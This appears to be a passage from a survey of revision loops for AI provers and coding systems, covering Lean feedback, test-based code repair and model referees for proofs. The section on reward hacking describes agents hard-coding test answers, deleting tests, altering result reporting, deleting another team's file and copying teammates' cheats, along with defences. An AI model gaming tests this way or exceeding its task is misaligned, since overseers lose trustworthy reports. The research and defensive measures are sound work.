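Many provers write a complete proof before Lean checks it. In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) trained such provers on their own failures instead of artificial ones. They noticed that very different wrong proofs produce the same few error messages. On MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, just three messages accounted for over half of one prover's errors. A repair learned on one problem may therefore well transfer to another.

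For the first round of training, they took problems for which the prover had written both a wrong proof and a correct one, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the reasoning that leads from the wrong proof to the correct one. They then ran the trained prover, kept the revisions that Lean accepted and trained on those as well. When it revises, the prover sees only the problem, the failed proof and Lean's messages about that proof. Leaving out other attempts keeps the prompt short no matter how many rounds of revision there are.

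The main test was PutnamBench, a set of problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. With 256 fresh attempts per problem, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 41 of 660. After the training, with a mixture of fresh attempts and revisions, it solved 110. A version trained only on successful first attempts solved 44, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. The fairest comparison is with the original prover in its own self-correction mode, which solved 86 with 184 attempts.

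The revising prover also generated about half as many tokens (word fragments), 476 million compared with 925 million, because a revision needs less new reasoning than a fresh proof. It processed nearly ten times as much input, but processing input takes far less compute than generating text.

Li and colleagues also work out when revision beats resampling. Let q be the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds and r the chance that a revision does. With n fresh attempts, the chance of solving the problem is

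1 − (1 − q)^n

In their simplest search, the prover chooses at random between starting afresh and revising one of its earlier failures, with equal chances for each option. The first attempt must be fresh, the second is fresh with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number of fresh attempts is therefore H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is only about 6 when n is 256. The chance of success becomes roughly

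1 − (1 − q)^H × (1 − r)^(n − H)

This is larger than the first expression exactly when r is larger than q. For example, if q is 0.1% and r is 0.5%, 256 attempts solve the problem 23% of the time without revision and 72% with it. The formula assumes that every failed proof is equally easy to fix, which is not true in practice, but it explains why revision matters most on problems the prover almost never solves without revision.

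The results by difficulty are consistent with this, though the numbers are small. Of the 38 MiniF2F problems that the original prover could not solve in 64 attempts, the trained prover solved 4 with fresh attempts only and 5 with revision only. It solved 7 with a random mixture of the two, and 10 with a mixture guided by a second model that predicted which failures were worth revising. Of 26 medium-difficulty problems, it solved 20 with fresh attempts but only 16 with revision alone.

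Even the trained prover rarely fixed any given error on the hard problems. A fifth of its errors came from `linarith`, a tactic that tries to derive a goal from known linear inequalities. It fixed only 0.07% of these, although such errors made up a quarter of the errors in its training data. The checker reports that `linarith` "failed to find a contradiction" whether the proof lacks one easily supplied inequality, the intermediate claim is false or the whole approach is hopeless. An error message shows where a proof failed, but the mistake that caused the failure may be much earlier in the proof.

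### Cascades and repetition

One early mistake in a Lean file can trigger dozens of later errors, since everything that depends on the faulty line fails too. A model that tries to fix them all may rewrite parts that were sound. In *SAGE*, Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) address this problem in a system that translates mathematical problems into Lean statements. Their loop gives the model only the first five errors and tells it to deal with the first one before the others.

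A reviser can also alternate between two fixes, each of which brings back the fault that the other removed. To prevent this, SAGE logs earlier attempts and why they failed, and includes the log in every revision prompt. Li and colleagues left out the history, but their search can always abandon a line of revisions and start afresh, which a loop that revises a single proof cannot do.

Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving*, tested a log of failed attempts in a loop with a single sequence of revisions. Their prover, Gemini 3.1 Pro, often repeated the same failed proof over several rounds. They recorded each failure by its error, remaining goals and local facts, and warned the model whenever the same situation recurred. On FATE-H, a set of 100 graduate algebra problems, the log raised the number solved within 32 rounds from 47 to 52. On 50 theorems from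 Lean's main library, the number stayed at 23.

### The strongest provers of late 2026

Searching Lean's library for relevant theorems made a much larger difference in the same experiment. Without the log, searching before the first attempt and after each failure raised the FATE-H score from 47 to 75, and the prover solved more problems in eight rounds with the search (56) than in 32 rounds without it. With both the search and the log, it solved 81. An error message can show that a theorem does not fit, but it does not identify one that would. On 30 hard olympiad problems, where the difficulty lies more in finding the idea, the search and the log together raised the score only from 8 to 12.

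The newest systems also split a proof into parts, which lets Lean check some of the strategy as well as the individual steps. LEAP, by Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), does this with general-purpose models. The system in *Turing Agent*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), does too. Its agents may divide a theorem into smaller claims only after proving in Lean that those claims together imply the theorem. Separate agents then prove the claims, revising a proof or dividing a claim further when Lean reports errors.

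Chen and colleagues used their system on research manuscripts that an OpenAI model had generated, choosing results that nobody had fully verified in Lean. It completed three of them. The hardest took 108 auxiliary claims. It bounds the variation in when a growing random logical formula becomes unsatisfiable. In another proof, Lean timed out when the system worked directly on a complicated sum. The system then proved a general inequality and applied it to the sum, a solution that was not in the timeout message.

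Turing Agent proved 82.7% of the 248 theorems in a standard test using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Claude Code, a general coding agent, proved 86.7% with the same model, so an elaborate design is not always necessary.

By August 2026, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* had solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, at an average of about six hours and $74 each. It is unclear how much revision contributed to this result, because Li and colleagues do not count Aleph among the systems that use compiler messages. The best system they do count, ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5, had solved 581.

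### When the formal statement is wrong

All these results concern formal statements, and Lean cannot check whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. Chen and colleagues used Turing Agent to translate 143 theorems from computer science papers into Lean. Depending on the model, 97% to 99% of the translations compiled, but only 57% to 62% also kept the original meaning, as judged by another language model.

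Hirtz and colleagues describe how a formal translation of a problem can look harmless but let a prover avoid solving it. The task "find all real x such that x² − 4 = 0" might become the claim that some set contains x exactly when x² − 4 = 0. A prover can then choose "the set of all x such that x² − 4 = 0", and Lean accepts the proof even though the prover never found 2 and −2. Asking for a list instead of a set prevents this when the answer is finite, because a list must name each member.

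A change that helps more proofs compile can also make translations less faithful. Jana and colleagues tested Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B on translating theorems and their proofs into Lean, with 32 attempts at each problem. Adding five randomly chosen examples to the prompt raised the share of problems with a proof that Lean accepted from 75.0% to 93.9%, but the share with an accepted proof of the right theorem fell from 40.2% to 31.6%.

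ProofBridge supplies relevant examples and then revises its output for up to five rounds, until Lean accepts the proof and a model judge finds that the formal theorem matches the original. It reached 95.5% on the first measure and 62.7% on the second. These gains come from additional training and better examples as well as the revision loop.

SAGE estimates more directly what a judge adds. On 300 competition problems with informal solutions supplied, 52.7% of the first drafts both compiled and satisfied a held-out grader. Revision from Lean's messages alone raised this to 75.0%, and adding critiques from a model judge raised it to 77.3%. By that judge's own standard, adding the critiques raised the pass rate from 74.7% to 93.7%. The judge and the held-out grader had passed almost the same share of statements without the critiques, so a 19-point rise with the judge and a 2.3-point rise with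 the held-out grader is consistent with over-optimisation. Without the informal solutions, the critiques helped more, raising the held-out score from 42.7% to 50.3%.

The held-out grader is also flawed. In the version without solutions, it gave its highest score, 55.3%, to a simpler system that wrote a guessed answer into about 71% of its statements. Hirtz and colleagues took the statements that compiled, compared their guesses with the known solutions, and found that almost half were wrong.

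Lean can help check a translation if a trusted formal version already exists, since a prover can try to derive each statement from the other. But any two true theorems trivially imply each other, because each can be proved without using the other. Jana and colleagues therefore allow only a few simple tactics in these proofs, and Hirtz and colleagues have a model look for proofs that ignore the other statement. Of 91 olympiad translations that had already passed the held-out grader, Hirtz and colleagues confirmed 70 in this way. They traced eight of the remaining cases to defects or unfinished parts in the human-written versions, and only one to a mistake by SAGE.

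A false formal statement is easier to detect because a prover may be able to disprove it. Logical Intelligence reports that Aleph found counterexamples to 15 formal statements in PutnamBench, about 2% of the total, when the benchmark was already being used to test provers. A statement that is true but different from the intended one has no counterexample, so someone has to read it to find the error.

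Much mathematics has no formal statement. By July 2026, volunteers had formalised 223 of the 398 problems set at the International Mathematical Olympiad since 1959. Geometry makes up 69% of the remaining problems but only 7% of the formalised ones, probably because arguments that rely on a diagram are awkward to express in Lean. Research papers require additional work because they often introduce concepts that the library lacks, and each new definition can introduce another change in meaning. When formalisation would take more work than the result justifies, the proof stays in ordinary language and a model verifier has to check it, which introduces false acceptances and false rejections that Lean avoids.

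## Revising code with tests and execution results

Few programs come with formal proofs, so most revision loops for code rely on tests. A test suite checks a program only on particular inputs, whereas a Lean proof holds for every case covered by its theorem. Tests therefore offer less certainty, but a failed run gives the reviser a lot of detail about what the program did.

### What a failed run shows

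A *compile error* appears before the program runs, while the compiler is translating the code into a form the computer can run. The error message gives the line where the compiler could not continue, but the mistake may be earlier. For example, a bracket left open on line 4 can cause an error on line 9. Because the program has not run, the message gives no evidence about whether the program's method is right.

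If a program crashes, it usually prints a *stack trace*, which lists the function calls in progress, the line each had reached and the type of error. Suppose the median function from the first section receives an empty list. Python raises an "IndexError" on the line that reads the middle element. The fault may be on that line, which does not allow for empty lists, or in the code that called the function after deleting every item. The trace shows both places, and the reviser has to decide which one is at fault.

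A *failed assertion* means the program finished but gave the wrong result, such as 3 instead of 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. It gives the reviser a concrete example to work through by hand, but it does not locate the fault.

A *timeout* shows only that the program did not finish within its time limit, which can happen because of either an endless loop or a slow algorithm. Timing the program on inputs of several sizes helps distinguish the two. If doubling the length of a list quadruples the running time, the program probably compares every pair of items and may need a different algorithm.

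### Assembling the repair prompt

A repair prompt normally contains the task description, the current program, the output of the failed run and an instruction to fix the fault without changing the tests. A large test run can print thousands of lines, so the loop has to shorten the output. The most useful parts to keep are the first failure, its final error message and the stack trace lines from the project's own code. The first failure often causes the later ones, as it does in Lean files.

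The prompt can also include the code of the failing test. This makes the requirement clearer, but it makes it easier for the model to write code that passes only that test. After each revision, the loop should run the whole suite, because a fix for one failure can break something that worked.

### What a pass proves

A test specifies the result that a program must give on a certain input. If the test is correct and the program gives a different result, the program is wrong, however many other tests it passes. (This assumes that the test behaves the same way every time. A test that depends on the network or the clock can fail at random.)

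Passing a test proves only that the program works on the tested input. A function that adds two 32-bit integers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years.

How far to trust a program that passes therefore depends on the model as well as the tests. Suppose the tests pass every right program and 5% of wrong ones, and the model writes a right program 10% of the time. Of 1,000 programs, 100 are right and all of them pass, while 45 of the 900 wrong ones also pass. An accepted program is then right 100 times out of 145, or 69% of the time. If the model writes right programs only 2% of the time, 20 right and 49 wrong programs pass, and an accepted program is right 29% of the time. In general, if p is the chance that a program is right and e is the share of wrong programs that pass, the share of accepted programs that are right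 is

p / (p + (1 − p)e)

More attempts raise the chance that some program passes the tests, but not the chance that a passing program is correct. The table compares how often a loop that resamples until a program passes ends with a correct program when it uses these tests and when it uses a sound verifier.

| Maximum attempts | p = 10%, sound verifier | p = 10%, tests | p = 2%, sound verifier | p = 2%, tests |
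|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27.1% | 25.9% | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 54.6% | 18.3% | 14.8% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 68.9% | 63.6% | 28.2% |

The incomplete tests barely reduce performance with three attempts. After 50 attempts, the loop has nearly reached its ceiling of 69% or 29%, which more computing power cannot raise.

A revision loop that stops at the first program to pass the tests has a similar ceiling on accuracy, but feedback can change it. If the test output raises the chance of a right program from 2% to 10% per attempt, the ceiling rises from 29% to 69%. But if the model also uses the output to fit its code to the tests, so that 20% of its wrong programs pass, the ceiling rises only to 36%.

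### Resampling against incomplete tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and counted a program as correct if it also passed the many tests added by the EvalPlus project in its extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task with each model, and 50 per MBPP task.

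Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For some weak models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so these models cannot match GPT-4o by resampling, even with unlimited attempts. Much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

Stroebl and colleagues examined 10 wrongly accepted programs by hand and found fairly ordinary faults. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to whole numbers, and the error went undetected because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow for large inputs.

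They also found that false acceptances become more common as the number of attempts grows. This happens because hard problems make up more of those still unsolved, not because the tests get worse. For example, if a model has a 50% chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of a set and a 0.5% chance in the other half, and the tests pass 5% of wrong programs, about 13% of the programs accepted after one attempt at each problem are wrong. If the model continues until every problem has an accepted program, about 48% are wrong, because nearly all the accepted programs for the hard problems are false acceptances.

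This matters most when a wrong program does real damage. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, submitting accepted programs is worthwhile only when more than 80% of them are right. At that ratio, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if the attempts were free. For some other models, false acceptances increased more slowly and the best limit was much higher.

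Later work uses the ceiling for planning. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives an exact formula for the chance of submitting a right answer, allowing for tasks of different difficulty and for mistakes that several models share. For a single model and task, it reduces to the calculation behind the table above. Iyengar fitted the formula to a small set of labelled examples and used it to choose how many attempts to make and which models to use. On unseen tasks, the best version came within 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight in every setting.

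Iyengar also reports that, across 17 models on HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that pass the original tests rises with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the result from Stroebl and colleagues, which concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model's wrong programs are more often nearly correct, so a larger share of them pass, but it writes so few wrong programs that they remain a small part of what passes. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 97% of its accepted programs are right. If a model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is 88%.

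The 5% in the worked example therefore depends on the model as well as the test suite. A team that switches to a better model has to measure its tests again, using wrong programs written by the new model.

### Tests that reject right programs

So far, the tests have passed every correct program. Real tests often reject some correct programs, as the history of SWE-bench Verified illustrates. This benchmark contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The model receives a problem description and the project's code, and must write a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The patch must then pass the tests that came with the original human fix, which the model does not see. Three engineers checked each task before the benchmark's release in 2024.

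OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch need not share. In another 18.8%, they checked behaviour that the description did not mention. Because the audited tasks were selected for difficulty, 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, but the flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

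One task is to add type hints (notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds) to the diagrams that a tool draws of code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the human programmer happened to create and which does not appear in the task description. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with "cannot import name 'get_annotation'".

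Another task describes one missing solution in a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic. The original human fix corrected three separate problems in that function, and its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem in the description but failed the tests for the other two.

A revision loop would handle these two cases differently from a benchmark that allows one attempt. A model that sees the import error could add a function with the expected name and pass, which would raise the score even though the first patch already worked. When the reason for a failure is less clear, the model might rewrite correct code to meet an unstated requirement. It is therefore worth checking, before revising, whether the task description requires what the failed test expects.

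OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review followed by a researcher's judgment found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. Some have tests that are too strict, while others have tests that check so little of the requested feature that incomplete patches pass. The engineers labeled tests that are too weak as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the automated review did so in 4.1%.

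### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

A patch can pass its tests and still be unsuitable for the project. Four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 265 AI-written patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The patches came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, and they did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch they reviewed. They approved 68% of the human patches, so some of their rejections of AI patches must reflect strictness or differences of opinion.

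Even after an adjustment for this, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, so they were ordinary false acceptances. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not designed to check. Passing the tests therefore establishes little about a patch as a whole. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch after receiving the maintainers' comments, so the result does not show that models could not have repaired the rejected patches.

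The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. This is far below the rate of over-strict tests in OpenAI's audit. At least part of the difference comes from OpenAI's choice of tasks that a capable model kept failing, which are more likely to have faulty tests.

### Tests that the model writes itself

Users rarely supply a full set of tests, so many systems ask the model to write its own. Wrong programs may pass these tests, as some did with *Reflexion* on MBPP, and the tests themselves may be wrong. To write a test, the model has to work out the correct result for some input, so a model that misread the task will probably make the same mistake in the test.

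Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExeCRE*, counted how often such feedback reports a fault in correct code. They ran each method for 20 rounds on 182 recent competition problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. TextGrad, an existing method, relies on a model's own judgment of the code. ConTested has the model write tests and revise them along with the program. The table gives the number of problems on which each method made this error, averaged over five runs.

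| Method | GPT-5.2 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 113.2 | 50.4 | 30.0 |
| ConTested | 104.6 | 48.4 | 10.0 |
| ExeCRE | 14.0 | 7.4 | 1.2 |

GPT-5.2's first programs were correct on about 114 of the 182 problems. The two older methods falsely reported errors at least once in the 20 rounds on almost as many problems.

ExeCRE tries to establish which tests deserve trust before using them. It works in four steps:

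1. The model writes 10 simple "brute-force" programs for the problem. These may be very slow, for instance because they try every possibility, but they are easier to get right than fast ones.
2. A model extracts the format and limits of the input from the problem description, and an ordinary program uses these to generate about 300 small random inputs.
3. All 10 programs run on the inputs, and a statistical method estimates each program's reliability from the pattern of agreement.
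4. If the best program's estimated reliability is at least 0.95, its outputs become the expected results for a large set of tests. Otherwise, the loop uses only the tests that came with the problem.

Dong and colleagues show why the third step needs more than a majority vote, using the example of a coupon valid for purchases of at least $25 and at least three items. Three programs apply these conditions correctly, two wrongly require more than $25, and two wrongly require more than three items. On a purchase of exactly $25 and three items, all four faulty programs reject the coupon, so the majority result is wrong. The statistical method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each program's error rate and, for each input, whether the majority or the minority is more likely to be reliable. Because it also uses the results from other purchases, it rates the three correct programs as clearly more reliable.

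GPT-5.2 solved 62.7% of the problems at first, 69.9% after TextGrad and 72.8% after ExeCRE. ConTested lowered the share to 55.6%, but this comparison left out a step in its original design, in which a stronger model or a person corrects the tests. GPT-5.2 might have seen these problems in training. Qwen and Llama, two older models, could not have, and ExeCRE's advantage over TextGrad was smaller with them (32.5% against 31.5% for Qwen and 21.0% against 19.4% for Llama).

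ExeCRE reduces misleading feedback much more than it improves accuracy. It gave GPT-5.2 misleading feedback on 99 fewer problems than TextGrad did, but solved only about five more. Most of the unnecessary revisions must have either kept a correct program correct or introduced errors that a later round fixed. Misleading feedback still wastes time. The few additional solutions may come partly from ExeCRE's larger set of tests, which can expose more real faults.

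The method also depends on the model's ability to write a correct brute-force program. The reference programs that ExeCRE adopted were correct 88.5% of the time for GPT-5.2 but only 50.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. On almost half of the problems, no program reached the threshold with DeepSeek-V3.2. Competition problems suit this approach because they usually have a slow, obvious solution, but a task like changing a website's layout has no brute-force version to compare with.

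### Programs that satisfy the tests without doing the task

A model that sees the failing median test could add a line that returns 2.5 whenever the list is 1, 2, 3, 4. An agent (a model that can edit files and run commands by itself) could instead delete the test or alter the program that reports the results. Researchers call such behaviour *reward hacking*. A later section covers the equivalent problem with judges, where a model over-optimises the judge's scores.

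The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan on 1 December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest rates, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

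These figures cover more than gaming code tests. They count cases where a model tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one case Faisal describes, an agent assigned to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. The tracker is good evidence that current models differ enormously in their tendency to cheat, but it does not measure what share of a particular model's passing programs came from cheating.

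The set-up also strongly affects how often agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Labelling the cheat as rejected gave little protection, and 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again with no earlier submissions in view, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none.

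Vaid studied teammates' work, not a model's own earlier attempts, but many revision loops put every earlier attempt into the prompt. If one of those attempts cheated, it may serve as an example for the model to copy, even though it appears alongside criticism. Removing that attempt from the history and restarting from the last version that didn't cheat seems safer than criticising it.

Cheating is probably more common than the detected cases suggest. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in records of agents' work on cybersecurity tasks. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss cases. NIST, the US standards institute, searched older evaluation records in a similar way and found agents that had solved SWE-bench Verified tasks using information they were not meant to have. People confirmed each case NIST reported,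 but the search could have missed others.

### Making tests harder to satisfy dishonestly

The simplest precaution is to run the final tests on a clean copy of the project, using test files the agent could not edit. This stops an agent from passing by altering the tests, but not from writing code that recognises particular inputs.

*Hidden tests* address that problem. The loop shows the model some tests and their output, and keeps others for the final decision. In the earlier example, 5% of wrong programs passed. If hidden tests catch four-fifths of those, only 1% pass. The share of accepted programs that are right then rises from 69% to 92% for the model that is right 10% of the time, and from 29% to 67% for the one that is right 2% of the time. Hidden tests protect less if the loop reports a hidden failure and lets the model try again, because even if the report says only "failed", the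 model can keep trying until a wrong program passes the hidden tests too.

*Generated cases* make memorising the answers impractical because the inputs can differ in every round. The correct results must come from another source, such as a trusted older version of the program or a brute-force program like those in ExeCRE.

*Property checks* test a relationship that must hold for any input, so they work without a known result. For example, adding 5 to every number in a list must raise its median by 5. The program that returns 2.5 only for 1, 2, 3, 4 fails this check because it returns 8 instead of 7.5 for 6, 7, 8, 9. The original faulty function, which always takes the upper of the two middle elements, passes it but fails a check that reversing the sign of every number reverses the sign of the median. It returns 3 for 1, 2, 3, 4 but −2 for −1, −2, −3, −4. Checking several properties can therefore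 catch faults that one would miss, though a program that satisfies them all may still be wrong.

*Review of the change* can find problems that no test covers. A reviewer checks the patch for edits to test files, code that mentions specific test inputs or silently ignores errors, and changes unrelated to the task. A simple program can detect edits to test files, but the other checks need a person or a model. Model reviewers also reject some correct patches.

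Iyengar measured this effect with a model that reviewed patches for 492 SWE-bench Verified tasks without running them. With one patch per task, 32.5% were right. Submitting only the patches that the reviewer considered more likely right than wrong reduced the share of tasks solved to 25.1%, because the reviewer rejected some right patches and there were no others to submit instead. The best plan was no review with one patch per task, lenient review with two, and stricter review with four or more.

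## Checking proofs written in ordinary language

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language mixed with formulas and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. Such a proof either establishes its theorem or does not, so a verdict on it is either right or wrong, which is often not true of a verdict on an essay. Lean cannot check a proof written this way, so a language model has to judge it, and the model can make mistakes.

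Comparing final answers cannot replace checking the proof, because many theorems have no final answer and a faulty argument can reach a correct one by luck. Human experts also make mistakes. On one large collection of model-written proofs, the human markers' estimated accuracy was 90.4%. Marking is difficult partly because the marker must decide how much a proof may leave out.

### An author and a referee

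Rethlas, a system for research problems, divides the work between two agents. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes how it works, having helped to build it:

1. An author agent writes a complete draft, made up of lemmas with their proofs and ending with the theorem in its original wording.
2. A new referee agent receives the draft and its references, but nothing about how the author arrived at them. It checks each small deduction, and whether the cited results exist and apply.
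3. The referee returns a summary, a list of critical errors, a list of gaps and some hints for repair.
4. If either list has an entry, the author revises the draft and another new referee reads it. Rethlas accepts the proof only when a referee reports zero errors and zero gaps.

The author keeps its context from round to round, including notes on failed approaches, so that it does not repeat them. The referee starts each round with a fresh context because the author's reasoning could make a bad step look natural. While developing a similar system, An, Ye and colleagues (2026, *QED*) found that a model that wrote and checked a proof in the same session tended to accept its own arguments. Moving the check to a separate call removed the shared context, but the same model still missed subtle flaws in its own proofs. A referee built on a different model may therefore catch more.

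Google DeepMind's Aletheia has three parts, which generate, verify and revise a proof in a cycle. It also searches the web to check theorems and avoid invented references, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research for the First Proof challenge, and a majority of assessors accepted Aletheia's solutions to six of them.

The referee's rules also affect what the author writes. On a question about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof, while Rethlas, using GPT-5.5, found a correct argument in 44 minutes. But Rethlas requires the author to quote every outside result in full, and the theorem the argument needed was in a copyrighted book. The author instead cited a theorem from a freely available survey, but that theorem's statement did not contain the fact the proof relied on.

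### How often the referee is wrong

A proof verifier's *precision* is the share of the proofs it accepts that are valid, and its *recall* is the share of valid proofs that it accepts. A verifier with low recall rejects many valid proofs. When precision is low, many of the accepted proofs are flawed, which can happen either because the verifier is lenient or because few of the proofs it reads are valid.

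The wording of the prompt can greatly change both measures. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tested two models with three prompts on the same 429 competition proofs, which experts had marked. The general prompt instructs the model to review each step. The marking prompt adds rules about which omissions to forgive. The strict prompt allows a pass only if every step is rigorously justified, and forbids the model from repairing the gaps it finds. Each verdict is the majority of five.

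| Prompt | Qwen3-30B precision | Qwen3-30B recall | GPT-OSS-120B precision | GPT-OSS-120B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 33.4% | 86.6% | 67.7% | 67.1% |
| Marking | 39.2% | 91.1% | 73.6% | 78.5% |
| Strict | 75.8% | 55.8% | 95.0% | 26.2% |

The published figures imply that about 22% of the proofs were valid. By that estimate, Qwen3-30B accepted roughly 48% of the flawed proofs with the general prompt and 5% with the strict one, but the share of valid proofs it rejected rose from 13% to 44%. The strict prompt is probably still better for a loop that stops at the first acceptance, although a 5% chance of accepting each flawed draft means about a 40% chance of accepting one within ten flawed drafts, if the verdicts are independent.

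Stronger models make the same kind of mistake. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to mark 48 flawed proofs of two hard olympiad problems, and it accepted seven. Its accuracy was 85%, but its precision was zero because none of the proofs were valid. It still accepted some flawed proofs when they took the majority of five verdicts or gave it a correct solution.

A stricter verdict may also depend more on a proof's style than on its mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B on solutions to problems with numerical answers. Half of the solutions reached the right answer. Of the solutions it accepted with the strict prompt, 65% had the right answer, compared with 58% for the general prompt and 50% for guessing. Training the model on expert-marked proofs raised its precision on another set of proofs from 23% to 54%, but barely changed it on the numerical problems. The researchers suspect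 that the model mainly learned to recognise missing justifications, not to follow the mathematics better.

Such shortcuts can score well on a set of test proofs. On one widely used set, a simple rule rejected every proof for a problem containing the word "triangle" and accepted other proofs only if they contained a row of dashes. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. The rule works because models often fail at geometry, and because the OpenAI models that wrote many of the valid proofs separate their sections with dashes.

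A reference proof can make verification easier. In *TCS-BENCH*, Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues (2026) give a small Gemini model a reference proof and accept a new proof if at least three of four verdicts are favourable. This verifier agreed with experts on over 90% of 100 proofs, of which 50 were valid and 50 flawed. The method suits a benchmark built from published theorems, but open problems have no reference proofs. Valid proofs of open problems are also rarer, which lowers a verifier's precision even if its error rates stay the same.

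### How one false acceptance spreads

In Rethlas, the author has to reread the whole draft in every round, which becomes harder as the proof grows. Danus, a later system, replaces the draft with a graph of accepted facts. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Danus*, describe the procedure:

1. A main agent plans the work and assigns directions to between three and nine workers, each of which typically tackles one small claim at a time.
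2. A worker writes a proof of its claim, lists the accepted facts that the proof uses, and submits it.
3. A new instance of the verifier checks the proof and can look up the facts it cites. If it rejects the proof, the worker revises it.
4. If the verifier accepts the proof, the claim joins the graph as a fact that any worker may use.
5. The run ends when the original theorem, or its refutation, becomes a fact.

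The main agent cannot add facts to the graph, so even its own ideas have to pass through a worker and the verifier.

Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts fact A, which claims that every matrix in some family has an inverse, although one does not. One worker uses A to prove B, and another uses B to prove C. Both proofs may be correct, because each only has to show that its conclusion follows from the facts it cites, so even a perfect check of either proof would not expose the error. C depends on A even though its proof never mentions A. If someone finds the mistake later, Danus removes A, B and C but keeps any fact that does not depend on A.

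In one combinatorics problem, the graph grew to 3,157 facts, with chains of up to 54 facts. The main theorem depended on 499 facts. If each of these had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be 61%. If each had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be below 1%. A fact with a faulty proof may still be true, so the real risk is probably lower, but even rare false acceptances matter in a proof of this size.

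The two accounts of Danus differ somewhat on how rare false acceptances are. Liu, Gao and colleagues report "essentially no false positives" on their test problems, with a few exceptions where a proof skipped steps or relied on a published result that was wrong. They rarely had to remove a fact. In later notes, Liu lists occasional false acceptances among the system's limitations and warns that false lemmas can pile up and ruin a run. Chen and colleagues avoid this risk by building graphs of claims in which Lean checks every deduction.

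One remedy is to use fewer, larger facts. Pharos, a successor to Danus for stronger models, re-proved a known conjecture in geometry with a graph of 273 facts, only four of which appear in the final proof. Using fewer facts leaves fewer places where a false acceptance could invalidate the final proof, though each fact has a longer proof to check.

Danus can also introduce errors when it turns its graph of correct facts into a paper, either by shortening arguments or by joining facts whose statements almost match. The verifier therefore checks the finished paper as a new piece of mathematics, and Danus revises the paper until it passes.

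### Proposing errors and then validating them

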